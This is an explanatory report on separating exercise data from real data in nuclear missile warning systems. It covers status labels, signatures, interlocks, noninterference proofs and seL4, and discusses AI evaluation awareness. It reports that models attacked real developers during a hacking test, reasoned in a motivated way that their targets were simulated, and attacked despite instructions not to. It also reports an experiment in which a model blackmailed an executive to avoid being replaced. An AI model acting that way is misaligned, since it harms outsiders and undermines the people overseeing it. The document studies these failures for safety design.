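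Researchers can also look inside the model, which represents text as long lists of numbers. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from those numbers whether the model is processing a test or an ordinary request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models it examined, using the layer of each model where the probe worked best. A probe does not depend on what the model writes, but it shows only that the numbers differ between tests and ordinary requests, and the model may not use that difference. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading models do not usually give to outsiders.

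A model told that a situation is real may still suspect a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were dealing with real users still put the chance of a test at 15 to 55 per cent. Some doubt is reasonable, because tests often include a statement that the situation is real, as Hawaii's missile drill did in 2018.

### The hacking test of July 2026

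In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with several models. In ten of them, a model acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Mythos 5, out of 43. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking and had deliberately left internet access on, so the exercise was connected to the real world, much as NORAD's test computer was connected to the live warning system in 1979.

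In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm. During the run, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

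This looks like a case of mistaking a real situation for a drill, but a model's statements are weak evidence of what it believes. AISI said in August that it did not yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses the record of its work into a summary and continues from that. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated simulated internet replies so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they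 asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The investigators then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly reduced attacks, which the facts about the maintainer had not done.

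One weakness of this experiment is that the replays were themselves simulated, so a model that doubted the added information would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues think this does not undermine their main findings on Mythos 5. They found a similar gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models they tested.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it took a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an invented AI persona. Human programmers use such files too, so the file was no evidence either way. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks caused it, but they lacked access to the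 training data that could confirm this. A warning officer reading such an explanation would see a list of specific observations, much like a KGB station's report, and might not notice that each observation was just as likely if the target was real.

To find out how common the behaviour was, the investigators built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Anthropic's later models in 1 per cent or fewer. These later models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, so their lower rates may mean that they are safer or only that they are better at detecting tests.

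GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It was right, but because every run was simulated, this figure cannot show how often it would wrongly call real results fabricated. Similarly, if an AI warning program correctly recognised every simulated attack in its trials, those trials would not show how often it would mistake a real attack for a simulated one.

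### When a different belief went with different behaviour

Other cases suggest that a model's view of what is real can affect what it does. In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One, an internal research model, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped the attack at once. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of the incident, it usually continued the attack.

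Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared its name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Because the model already knew the company was real, more evidence of that would not have corrected its mistake.

Mythos 5 was also involved in one of these incidents. Modest hints that it was on the real internet made no meaningful difference to its actions, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence. That result is hard to reconcile with AISI's replays, in which the model continued despite explicit statements that the maintainer was real, though the tasks and the evidence differed. Neither investigation shows how much evidence would be enough in a new situation.

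In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said. A monitoring program that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 record also relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues found a much larger difference in a 2025 experiment for Anthropic. They put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it said it was in a test. This is a correlation, since something else in a run could have influenced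 both the statement and the blackmail.

Experiments that change a model's reasoning or internal activity are better evidence that awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* summarises work in which reasoning about being tested reduced models' covert rule-breaking, and removing that reasoning could increase it. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness changed the models' behaviour.

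Believing that a situation is a test can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it took the situation to be real, whereas the models in the hacking incidents used the idea of a simulation to justify going ahead. In a warning centre, a model that decided it was in an exercise might dismiss the attack on the screen. It might also play along and report the attack with full confidence, as a crew does in a drill. An officer receiving that report could not tell whether the model had mistaken the exercise for reality or had recognised it as an exercise and played its part.

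### Nuclear wargames between language models

The most alarming results on AI and nuclear weapons come from wargames, where the crisis is invented. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulation at King's College London. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in scenarios such as a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

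The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 in tactical use is a difference of three appearances, which could easily be chance. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate an accident. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

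The rates of nuclear use, which Payne calls remarkably high by historical standards, do not measure how often the models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, because the models may have treated the game as a game. Turns were numbered and territory was scored. In one game Claude justified an aggressive move by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which is a good reason to act for a player trying to win. Payne did not run a version that the models had good reason to think was real, and such a version would be hard to build because models doubt even a plain statement that their users are real.

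Still, knowing it is a game does not by itself make players use nuclear weapons. In a 2018 study of Cold War wargames, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that American officials and officers were mostly reluctant to use them, even though they knew the crisis was invented. Playing in front of colleagues may also have restrained them in a way that has no equivalent for a model.

Comparisons within Payne's study are more informative than the overall rates, because the models were playing a game in every condition. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Treating the crisis as a game cannot explain that difference. The deadline might explain it, but Payne cautions that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, whose other features could be responsible.

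Missile warning always involves a deadline, so this result is worth testing there. But the models in Payne's games played national leaders who could see what the other side had done. They never had to decide whether a report of an attack was real.

### What a warning officer could do with a model's guess

Suppose a model labels an incoming attack report as a likely exercise. To decide how much weight to give that label, the duty officer needs to know how often the model applies it to exercises and how often it would apply it to real attacks. The armed forces could measure the first rate in their own drills, but they cannot measure the second for a mass missile attack because none has ever happened.

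The rates from existing studies can't be applied directly to military early warning. The models in those studies judged text that often contained clues, such as a mention of grading, which a realistic exercise would leave out so that the crew takes it seriously. A real mass attack might also look like an exercise to a language model, because every such attack in its training text was fictional or simulated.

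A model's guess about whether warning data is real is therefore evidence of unknown reliability. An officer could treat it as a reason to check the sensors or telephone another command post, but not to dismiss a warning or act on one. It would be safer to have rules ensuring that officers and software know from another source whether an exercise is running.

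## How should a system keep exercise data and real data apart?

Warning officers who see an attack with no exercise label on it need to know how likely it is to be real, and that depends heavily on how often drills leak. The numbers in this example are invented. Staff inject simulated attacks into a warning system 1,000 times a year, and the label that marks them as simulated disappears once in 10,000 times. Leaked drills then cause 0.1 alarms a year, or one a decade. A real attack has a yearly chance of 0.001, and the system detects it 99 per cent of the time. The probability that an unlabelled alarm is real is

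P = (a × d) / (a × d + n × q × c)

where *a* is the yearly chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting it, *n* the number of injections a year, *q* the chance that one loses its label, and *c* the chance that a leak also appears on a second sensor channel. If there is only one channel, *c* is 1.

| Arrangement | *c* | Leaked alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 0.1 | About 1% |
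| Two channels; a leak reaches the second 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.001 | About 50% |
| The same, but one simulator feeds both channels half the time | 0.505 | 0.0505 | About 2% |

(Requiring both channels to report would lower the detection rate slightly, which the table ignores.)

The second channel makes an alarm about fifty times more credible, but nearly all of that gain is lost when the channels share a simulator. To make an alarm 99 per cent likely to be real, engineers would have to cut the rate of lost labels to one in a million with separate channels, or to about one in 50 million with a shared simulator.

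Nobody knows the real value of *a*. If it were ten times higher, the figure for one channel would be about 9 per cent. The leak rate in the example is optimistic compared with NORAD's early record. Test data entered its warning system as real on 9 November 1979 and on 5 and 6 March 1980, though the unit that runs such tests says none has gone wrong since. Designers cannot change *a*, but they can reduce the number of injections, the share that lose their labels and the share that reach both channels.

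### Separate machines, one-way links and special formats

The surest protection is to keep simulated attacks off live equipment, as NORAD did for software tests once it had a separate site. A machine that shares no cable, radio link or disk with the live system cannot send it anything. But people still have to copy tested programs onto the live machines, and they can accidentally copy a forgotten test scenario too.

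Equipment also changes roles. For example, the training set in Colorado Springs may replace a damaged ground station. Before such a machine goes live, technicians should erase its stored data and restart it from a clean copy, though it is tempting to skip this step in a war. Systems with separate outputs may also share inputs. Hayes describes how the same infrared satellites and control station supply two US warning networks, one for national leaders and one for commanders in a region such as Europe or the Pacific. A simulated launch that entered before the networks divide could reach both.

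Exercises are better with real background data, such as the day's satellite traffic. A one-way link, or data diode, can supply it without letting exercise data into the live system. In the usual design, the live side has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and the exercise side has only a light detector, so no software fault or mistaken command can send anything back through the fibre. Exercise data could still reach the live system through an ordinary cable that someone adds for maintenance. The link also lets a real launch appear on the training screens, where trainees would assume it was part of the drill. That does no harm as long as another crew is watching the live screens. A one-way link cannot protect the live system during an end-to-end test, because the test has to send simulated data through that system.

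For those tests, engineers can put the simulated data in a format that live software cannot read as an attack. NORAD did something similar when it removed the field for missile numbers from its line checks. Loral Defense Systems (1992), a US contractor, specified messages for networked vehicle simulators, with a field in every packet for the number of the exercise that produced it. Equipment built for ordinary military traffic should fail to read such a packet.

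Translating simulated data into a real format removes this protection. Militaries want simulators to exchange data with real ships and aircraft, so companies sell gateways that convert simulated objects into the formats of real data links. Antelius (2016), writing for one such company, says training and testing may depend on integrating real units into simulated scenarios. Once a gateway has converted an invented aircraft into an ordinary link message, only a label distinguishes that message from one about a real aircraft. A special format also limits testing, because if the live software cannot read a message as an attack, the test checks the communications line but not how the software responds to an attack.

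### Status labels, and the test that became a tsunami warning

The best-developed public example of a status label is in the Common Alerting Protocol, an international message format for public warnings of every kind. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, published by a standards body, requires every alert to have one of five values:

| Status | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|
| Actual | All the intended recipients may act on it |
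| Exercise | Only designated exercise participants may act on it |
| System | Use it for the internal running of the alert network |
| Test | Disregard it; it is for technical testing only |
| Draft | Do not act on it in its present form |

Distinguishing "Exercise" from "Test" is useful because participants in an exercise have to respond to its messages, while nobody should respond to a technical test. But the exercise's identifier goes in an optional free-text note, which is a weakness because software may not look for it there.

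Military formats have similar labels. In NIEM, a US government vocabulary for exchanging data, *mo:OPEXCodeSimpleType* lists six values for an event: exercise, operations/reality, reconstruction, simulation, test and training. "Reconstruction" is for replaying a past event. It is useful because a recording of a genuine launch is neither invented nor current.

Some labels are a single letter, such as the one that gives an object's identity in an older US code for map symbols. Carmenta's *MIL-STD-2525C Appendix A SIDC identifiers*, a guide to the company's mapping software, lists H as hostile and K as "faker", a friendly unit playing an enemy in an exercise. H and K differ in two bits in the standard computer code for text, so a single parity bit would not detect a change from one to the other. It would also have missed the false missile counts of June 1980.

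A label also has to mean the same thing to the receiver as to the sender. On 6 February 2018 the US National Weather Service sent its routine monthly tsunami test. AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, passed it to phones along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean as a real warning. NPR (2018) reported that the company admitted the header contained the word "test" but said the machine-readable code marked the message as real. Later that day AccuWeather (2018) said instead that the coding was "conflicted" and indicated either a warning or a test. The weather service replied that it had checked and that the message was "coded as a test message", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tsunami alert startles Jersey Shore, East and Gulf Coasts* (2018).

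The most convincing explanation came from Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University who collects weather service data. He told the Associated Press that the message did have a "T" for test, but also reused the tracking number of an earlier tsunami warning. WHYY's *False alarms highlight weaknesses in national alert system* (2018) quotes him as saying that this probably confused AccuWeather's computers, and that the weather service had recycled such numbers for years. If his account is correct, both sides were partly right, because the message was properly labeled as a test but its tracking number linked it to a real event.

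Tests leaked again that year. According to AccuWeather, Herzmann found after an incident in Alaska that a version of the message with the machine-readable code had been read correctly as a test. AccuWeather also listed earlier leaks in Texas and on the West Coast. It had an interest in blaming the weather service, but repeated leaks through different companies suggest a problem with the messages. A sound format would keep status in one field that overrides every other, and would use separate ranges of tracking numbers for tests and real events, so that a receiver could notice when a message's number contradicts its status.

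### Signing the label

Anyone with access to a network can type the word "exercise", but a cryptographic signature ties the label to a known sender. The sending device condenses the whole message, including the label, into a short number and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Receivers hold a matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. The check fails if a fault or an intruder changes any character of the message. The error-checking codes that NORAD adopted in 1980 do not protect against an intruder, who can alter a message and then recalculate the code.

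The strongest arrangement gives sensors keys that sign data as real and gives simulators different keys that sign data as exercise. A simulator then cannot produce a message that passes as real, no matter what data its operator loads or where someone connects it. If NORAD's computers had been able to check signatures in November 1979, they could have distinguished the test scenario from sensor data before forwarding it.

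A signature proves where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it should have been sent. The mistaken emergency alert of February 1971, for example, carried the day's genuine code word. Recorded sensor data also keeps its valid signature when an exercise team plays it back, so each signature must cover the time and a serial number, and receivers must reject old messages. Some tests stimulate the sensor itself, such as by shining a test lamp into an infrared detector. Unless technicians first switch the sensor to an exercise key, it will sign the result as real. If they then forget to switch it back, it will sign data from real launches as exercise data.

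Receivers will also get genuine warnings that they cannot verify, because keys expire and allies use different equipment. OASIS makes signatures optional, and a receiver that cannot check the signature on an alert must still process the alert and should notify the user. That is sensible for a flood siren, where a false alarm does little harm and a missed flood can kill. In missile warning, it would leave officers with minutes to decide how to treat an unverified label.

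### Carrying the label through fusion, summaries and screens

A warning centre combines thousands of messages, but a sensor's signature covers only one. When a program merges several radar tracks, or a language model condenses a page of reports, the result is a new message that no sensor has signed. The software that combines the data must therefore work out a label for the new message and sign it.

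The better method is to compute two pictures, a live one that uses only real inputs and an exercise one that may use both real and simulated inputs. A real launch during an exercise then appears on the live picture with no doubt about its status. This takes twice the computing, and the fusion program must keep a separate memory for each picture, or invented tracks will remain in its records after the exercise ends. A simpler method is to compute one picture and label each result real if every input was real, exercise if every input was exercise, and mixed otherwise. This also prevents simulated data from passing as real, but during a large exercise almost everything would be labelled mixed, because one invented track in a picture built from 300 sensors would be enough. Officers who saw "mixed" on everything for a week would have reason to doubt a real missile.

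Deleting duplicate reports can also lose an exercise label. According to Hayes, US warning centres receive each report twice, first over a fast route and then over a slower one designed to survive an attack, and software deletes the later copy. If the first copy had lost its exercise label, the software would delete the copy that still had it, unless it compared the two copies' labels first.

For summaries, the safest place for the label is outside the text. Ordinary software can sort messages by status, give a language model one batch at a time, and stamp the batch's label on whatever the model writes, so the model cannot drop it. A label inside the text can be lost when the text is shortened. Most people see an alert's short phone notification first, and some see nothing else. In the tsunami test, that notification did not include the word "test", though anyone who opened the full alert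 could read that it was one, according to Engadget's *Botched tsunami warning test is the latest false alarm* (2018).

Screens need to show the exercise label too, at all times. Hawaii's officers heard the label only at the beginning and end of a recording that also contradicted it. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525D*, a 2014 standard for map symbols that a later edition has replaced, puts different frames around the symbols for real, exercise and simulated objects, and adds "-T" to training tracks. The colours are less helpful, since a faker (a friendly object playing an enemy in an exercise) is red like a real enemy. The standard also lets operators reduce clutter by showing objects as plain dots, which have no frame and therefore no exercise mark.

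A coloured border around the whole screen would still be visible in that setting. Software should switch it on and off according to the signed labels in the data. If a person has to do it, the border will sometimes stay on after an exercise, and any real attack during that time would appear to the crew marked as an exercise.

### Blocking real actions

All of these measures can fail, so the system should also limit what drill data can trigger if it reaches the live system. The need for this was clear on 1 July 2016, when a Taiwanese patrol vessel in harbour accidentally fired a supersonic anti-ship missile before an exercise. An unnamed defence ministry official told Defense News (2016) that a sailor had switched the system from simulation mode to combat mode and then given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. The missile flew about 75 kilometres, almost exactly that distance,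 according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016). It hit a real fishing boat and killed the skipper.

Chen reports in *MND explains cause of missile incident* that the ministry's investigation blamed missteps, broken procedures and unclear instructions. But those mistakes could not have killed anyone if the crew had been rehearsing on a circuit without live missiles. There was also no way to stop the missile in flight. According to Liberty Times Net, the ministry explained that the missile had no self-destruct device because technicians fit one only for formal exercises, and the navy had classified this event as a "test of training results".

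An interlock would prevent this kind of accident by making simulation and live fire mutually exclusive. For example, the simulator could receive power only through a switch that disconnects the launcher. In a warning centre, a similar switch would cut the links that alert forces. The interlock should depend on the simulator's power or cable rather than on labels in the data, because the label is missing when exercise data leaks.

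However, a real attack could come during the exercise, while those links are cut. Blocking only orders based on exercise data avoids this problem but again relies on the labels. Duplicate equipment could avoid both problems. Hayes notes that two US satellite control sites can run in parallel and that both can release data. If staff ran an exercise at one site with its outgoing links cut, the other could still warn of real launches.

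The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses also requires operators in the regional warning network to take two separate actions before they release a missile report. Like the confirmation prompt in Hawaii, this can prevent an accidental release, but it doesn't stop an operator who wrongly believes the threat is real. A site commander may reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis. If false data gets out, operators can shut off the outgoing system until someone has fixed the fault, but this also blocks true reports.

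### What should a missing label mean?

Sooner or later an attack report will arrive without a valid label, and the system needs a rule for it. Each possible default has a different cost, and each gives an enemy inside the network a different opportunity:

| A missing label means | If the attack is simulated | If the attack is real | What an enemy gains by deleting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | False alarm | Warning goes out | False alarms during the other side's exercises |
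| Exercise | Nothing happens | Officers may ignore it | A hidden attack |
| Unknown | A check and some precautions | Warning goes out after a check | Delay, and crews who grow tired of checking |

"Exercise" is the worst default label in a system that detects attacks, because one broken field could suppress a real warning. "Real" is the traditional default, but it can cause false alarms, as an incident at Atlanta's airport showed in April 2006. An X-ray machine showed a screener an image of a suspicious device. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the machine's software inserted such images to keep screeners alert and normally displayed "This is a test" after a short delay. This time the message did not appear. The screener pressed a button that should have revealed a test, but nothing happened, according to AviationPros. Staff searched the bags on the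 belt, found no device, and closed the checkpoints for two hours. One airline put its losses at more than $1.3 million, as reported in AviationPros' *Delta*.

The staff were right to treat the image as real once the label had failed, because a bag with a bomb in it might already have left the belt. A two-hour closure is also acceptable, because the same rule would catch a real bomb. But in nuclear warning, acting on a false alarm could start a war.

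"Unknown" avoids having to choose between acting fully and doing nothing. Officers can weigh each possible step separately. A step is worth taking if

P × B > (1 − P) × H

where *P* is the chance that the attack is real, *B* the benefit of the step if it is, and *H* the harm if it is not. At the 1 per cent of the single-channel example, the benefit has to be more than 99 times the harm. A conference call easily meets that test, and so does checking the sensors directly, or finding out where the president is. Launching missiles fails it by an enormous margin, and would still fail at 50 per cent.

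The permitted steps should be protective, easy to reverse and hard for a foreign observer to misread. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft is reversible, but a rival might see the engines start.

An "unknown" label also needs a time limit, since the people deciding may have only eight minutes. The duty officer could immediately ask the exercise director whether a simulation is running. If no answer comes within, say, a minute, the officers should stop trying to resolve the label and decide based on what the sensors report directly. The missing label would then count neither for nor against an attack. The weakness is that crews may treat every "unknown" as real from habit, or as a nuisance if it comes up often. The label would be rare enough to take seriously at one leak a decade, but not at one a week.

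Existing formats have no "unknown" option for whether data is real or from an exercise. The Common Alerting Protocol accepts "Unknown" for an alert's urgency, severity and certainty, but not for its status. An alert with no status is invalid, so software that discards invalid messages in effect treats it as an exercise. NIEM's list has no "unknown" value either. Military map symbols include "unknown" and "pending", even for objects in an exercise, but these terms describe whose object it is, not whether it exists.

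The right default also depends on who receives the warning. Hayes found that US doctrine for regional missile warning deliberately puts speed first and accepts more false reports, because short-range missiles arrive within minutes and soldiers need time to take cover, while warning for the president has to be unambiguous. The same unlabelled report could therefore be treated as real for troops near a shelter and as unknown for national leaders, provided that it stays marked as uncertain when it passes from one network to the other.

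An enemy who can forge labels does not need to exploit the default, because a false "exercise" label would suppress a real warning under any of the three rules. An exercise label should therefore require the strongest proof. It should carry the signature of the exercise staff and the number of an exercise that a separate register lists as running, and it should never apply to data that a live sensor has signed as real.

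Such a register is powerful but easy to misuse. If each of the 1,000 injections in the example lasts ten minutes, simulations run for about 2 per cent of the year. An unlabelled attack that appears at any other time is very unlikely to be leaked simulation data, unless a machine has stored old data. During a simulation, the chance that an unlabelled attack is real drops to about one in 5,000, assuming that an enemy picks the moment at random. But an enemy who had read the schedule would choose to attack during a simulation. Officers should therefore use the register to find out whom to telephone, not as permission to ignore what they see.

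### What may an AI component decide?

An AI component should be able to read an authenticated label and report when the content does not match it, but it should not be able to set or override labels.

A program could usefully report conflicts between a message's label and other data. It could flag a message labelled real that matches a scenario in the exercise library, a report labelled exercise that coincides with a launch detected by a live satellite, or a test that has the tracking number of a real event, as in the tsunami case. Ordinary software can find exact matches. A language model might also recognise an edited scenario, or a report whose status field is "real" but whose free text mentions a drill.

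Most of the model's reports would be wrong, however. NORAD held about 1,620 missile display conferences in 1979. If a model had reviewed them all and wrongly reported a conflict in 1 per cent, it would have reported about 16 false conflicts that year. If leaks occurred at the example's rate of 0.1 a year and the model caught nine in ten, it would report about 180 false conflicts for every true one. A report would therefore be enough to justify telephoning the exercise director, but far too unreliable to justify changing a label.

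An exercise label is valuable because only the source can set it. Letting a model set it too could have benefits, since a model could compare thousands of messages in the time an officer takes to read one, and might restore an obviously missing label before anyone scrambled a fighter. But nobody further along could then tell whether "exercise" meant that a simulator had signed the data or that a model thought it looked simulated. A model's impression is much weaker evidence than a signature, since models often take real sessions for tests, as Li and colleagues found. An enemy who could slip a sentence about a drill into an intelligence report might also change a model's opinion, but could not change a signed field.

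A model that receives the exercise label may also behave differently than it would in an attack, which would make the exercise a poor test of the model. One solution is to withhold the label from the program that judges whether an object is a missile, and have separate software attach the label to the result. Only the component that looks for conflicts receives both the label and the result.

For AI agents that take actions, the block on acting on exercise data has to be outside the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after an explicit instruction not to, so a label in an agent's instructions may not be enough to stop it. It is safer to build the check into the tools. The software that repositions a satellite or drafts an alert order would check the status of the data behind each request and refuse any request based on exercise data, whatever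 reasons the agent gave.

### Does separation spoil the training?

People who run exercises have a serious objection to this separation. A crew that sees "exercise" on every screen knows that nothing is at stake, so it practises the procedure but not the doubt and fear of a real attack. The airport images exist for this reason. Screeners are more likely to miss rare objects than common ones, so the machines show them fake weapons without telling them in advance. A system whose parts have only been tested separately, on copies, may also fail when a real warning has to pass through all of them.

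Trainees do not need all the information that the machines need. The airport software had its image marked as a test from the start and was only supposed to delay telling the screener. A warning system could likewise hide the exercise label from a training crew's screens while still sending it to every computer, the supervisor and the outgoing links. In Atlanta, the only display meant to reveal the test failed, so a second person needs an independent way to see the label. This method suits only crews who are not on live duty. Crews on live duty should never have to guess whether an alert is a drill, because surprise drills teach them that a convincing attack may be false.

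End-to-end tests are harder to replace. Engineers can cover much of the chain with overlapping tests. One test runs from the sensor to the fusion computer, and the next starts partway along that route and continues to the command posts. Each test needs only part of the live system. Overlapping tests can still miss faults that appear only when everything runs at once under a heavy load, so some full tests remain necessary, with advance notice, an open telephone line and the links to the forces cut.

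Those tests are best kept few because, under the formula, leaks rise in proportion to the number of injections. If only 150 of the 1,000 injections in the example needed the live system, the other 850 could be used to train crews on separate machines, with the labels hidden and no weapons connected. The expected number of leaks would then fall from 0.1 to 0.015 a year, and the chance that an unlabelled alarm on a single channel was real would rise from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

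## How could anyone check that the separation holds?

All the leak rates used so far, such as one lost label in 10,000, are invented. An armed force would have to measure its real rate. For some software, it could go further and prove mathematically that exercise data cannot affect the live side. It would have to test everything else, including the people and any AI, with simulated attacks, which can themselves leak.

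### What noninterference means

Checking the separation means proving a property that computer scientists call noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it as an exact way to state security rules. For military secrecy, it requires that nothing a user with top-secret access does can change what an uncleared user sees. Applied to a warning system, it requires that nothing done on the exercise side can change what the live side shows.

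In a simple example, a computer has two users. An exercise controller can inject simulated missiles, and a duty officer can look at the live screen. The computer counts simulated missiles separately from the real missiles that the sensors report, and the live screen shows only the real count.

To check one sequence of events, list everything that happened, delete the controller's actions and run the rest again. Say the controller injects two missiles, a satellite reports one, and the officer looks. The screen shows one missile, and it still shows one when the injections are deleted. The computer has noninterference if the officer sees the same thing in both runs for every possible sequence. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes this condition roughly as

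test(α, a) = test(purge(α), a)

where α is the sequence of actions, purge(α) is the same sequence without the controller's actions, *a* is the officer's look at the screen, and test gives what the screen then shows.

The condition requires that an exercise neither put simulated missiles on the live screen nor keep real ones off it. Suppose both counts share a memory with room for 100 missiles. If the controller injects 100 simulated missiles, the memory has no room for the satellite's report of a real one, and the live screen shows nothing.

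Nobody can try every sequence, because there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem reduces the task to checking single steps. Call two states of the computer alike if the officer cannot tell them apart, which here means that they have the same real count. The theorem then has three conditions:

- Alike states give the officer the same display.
- An injection leaves the computer in a state like the one before it.
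- The same action, taken in two alike states, leads to two states that are again alike.

If all three hold for every step, they hold for sequences of any length. The shared memory meets the first two but not the last. An empty memory and one full of simulated missiles look alike to the officer, but the same satellite report raises the real count only in the empty one.

End-to-end tests deliberately break plain noninterference because simulated missile data has to pass through live equipment. Rushby analyses a version that lets one side affect another only through named components. In a warning system, the rule could be that simulated data reaches live equipment only through the device that signs it as exercise data. Rushby notes that what the named components must do is a separate problem. A proof of the rule would show that all simulated data had gone through the signing device, but not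 that the device had labelled it correctly.

Even the mathematics was hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of these cases was incorrect, and Rushby argued that a later theorem by other researchers was wrong too, so he had a computer check the new proof.

### A proved kernel and its assumptions

The best-known proof of this kind for working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that decides which other programs may use which memory and devices. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. The kernel divides a computer into partitions that can communicate only through channels set up in advance. Engineers could put live warning software in one partition and exercise software in another, with a single channel from the live partition to the exercise partition. There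 is no public record of anyone proving this for a missile warning system.

The proof builds on an earlier one, which showed that the code does exactly what its specification requires and took about 25 person-years. Murray and colleagues found no leak that required a change to the code, but they found operations, such as deleting certain access rights, that could let one partition affect another. Whoever sets up the system has to rule these out between partitions.

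The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but that developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it. Such defects can undermine separation. In July 2026 the developers fixed a fault in how the kernel switches between programs on some Arm processors. With unlucky timing, one program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains that this affected verified versions too, because the proof assumes that the switching code works. *seL4 News* reports that the next release fixed further problems outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported.

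The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other assumptions. The hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines written in the processor's own language must work correctly, as must any devices that write directly to memory. The proof also doesn't cover timing. A delay cannot put a simulated missile on a live screen, but a program in one partition can slightly overrun its time and delay the next, so the proof doesn't rule out a busy exercise delaying a real warning.

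The proof doesn't cover a wrongly set switch, because it applies only once someone has configured the system correctly. When the Australian ground station sent test data as real in March 1980, a perfect kernel at NORAD would have received simulated missiles on its live input and correctly handled them as live data. The seL4 developers offer a partial remedy. Engineers can list the permitted connections in a file, and on some versions the start-up software provably sets up exactly those connections, but someone still has to check the switch.

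A proved kernel can confine an AI model whatever the model does, since Murray and colleagues assumed that every program in a partition was malicious. But nobody can prove that the model's answers are correct, because that would take an exact specification of the right answer for every input. Developers train models on examples because they cannot write such a specification.

Retraining the live model on unmarked drills would also carry exercise data past the kernel. Noninterference forbids this, but the data would still get across in a file that someone copied months later.

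### Breaking the label on purpose

Engineers can use fault injection to test the parts they cannot prove. This means deliberately causing a fault to see what the system does. On a duplicate system, they send a simulated attack down the chain, damage its status label at one stage, such as the radar link, the fusion program or the summary, and record what reaches the duty officer's screen. They then repeat the test with a recorded real launch, because a damaged label can hide a real missile as well as make a simulated one look real.

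| Fault | What the testers do | Safe result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
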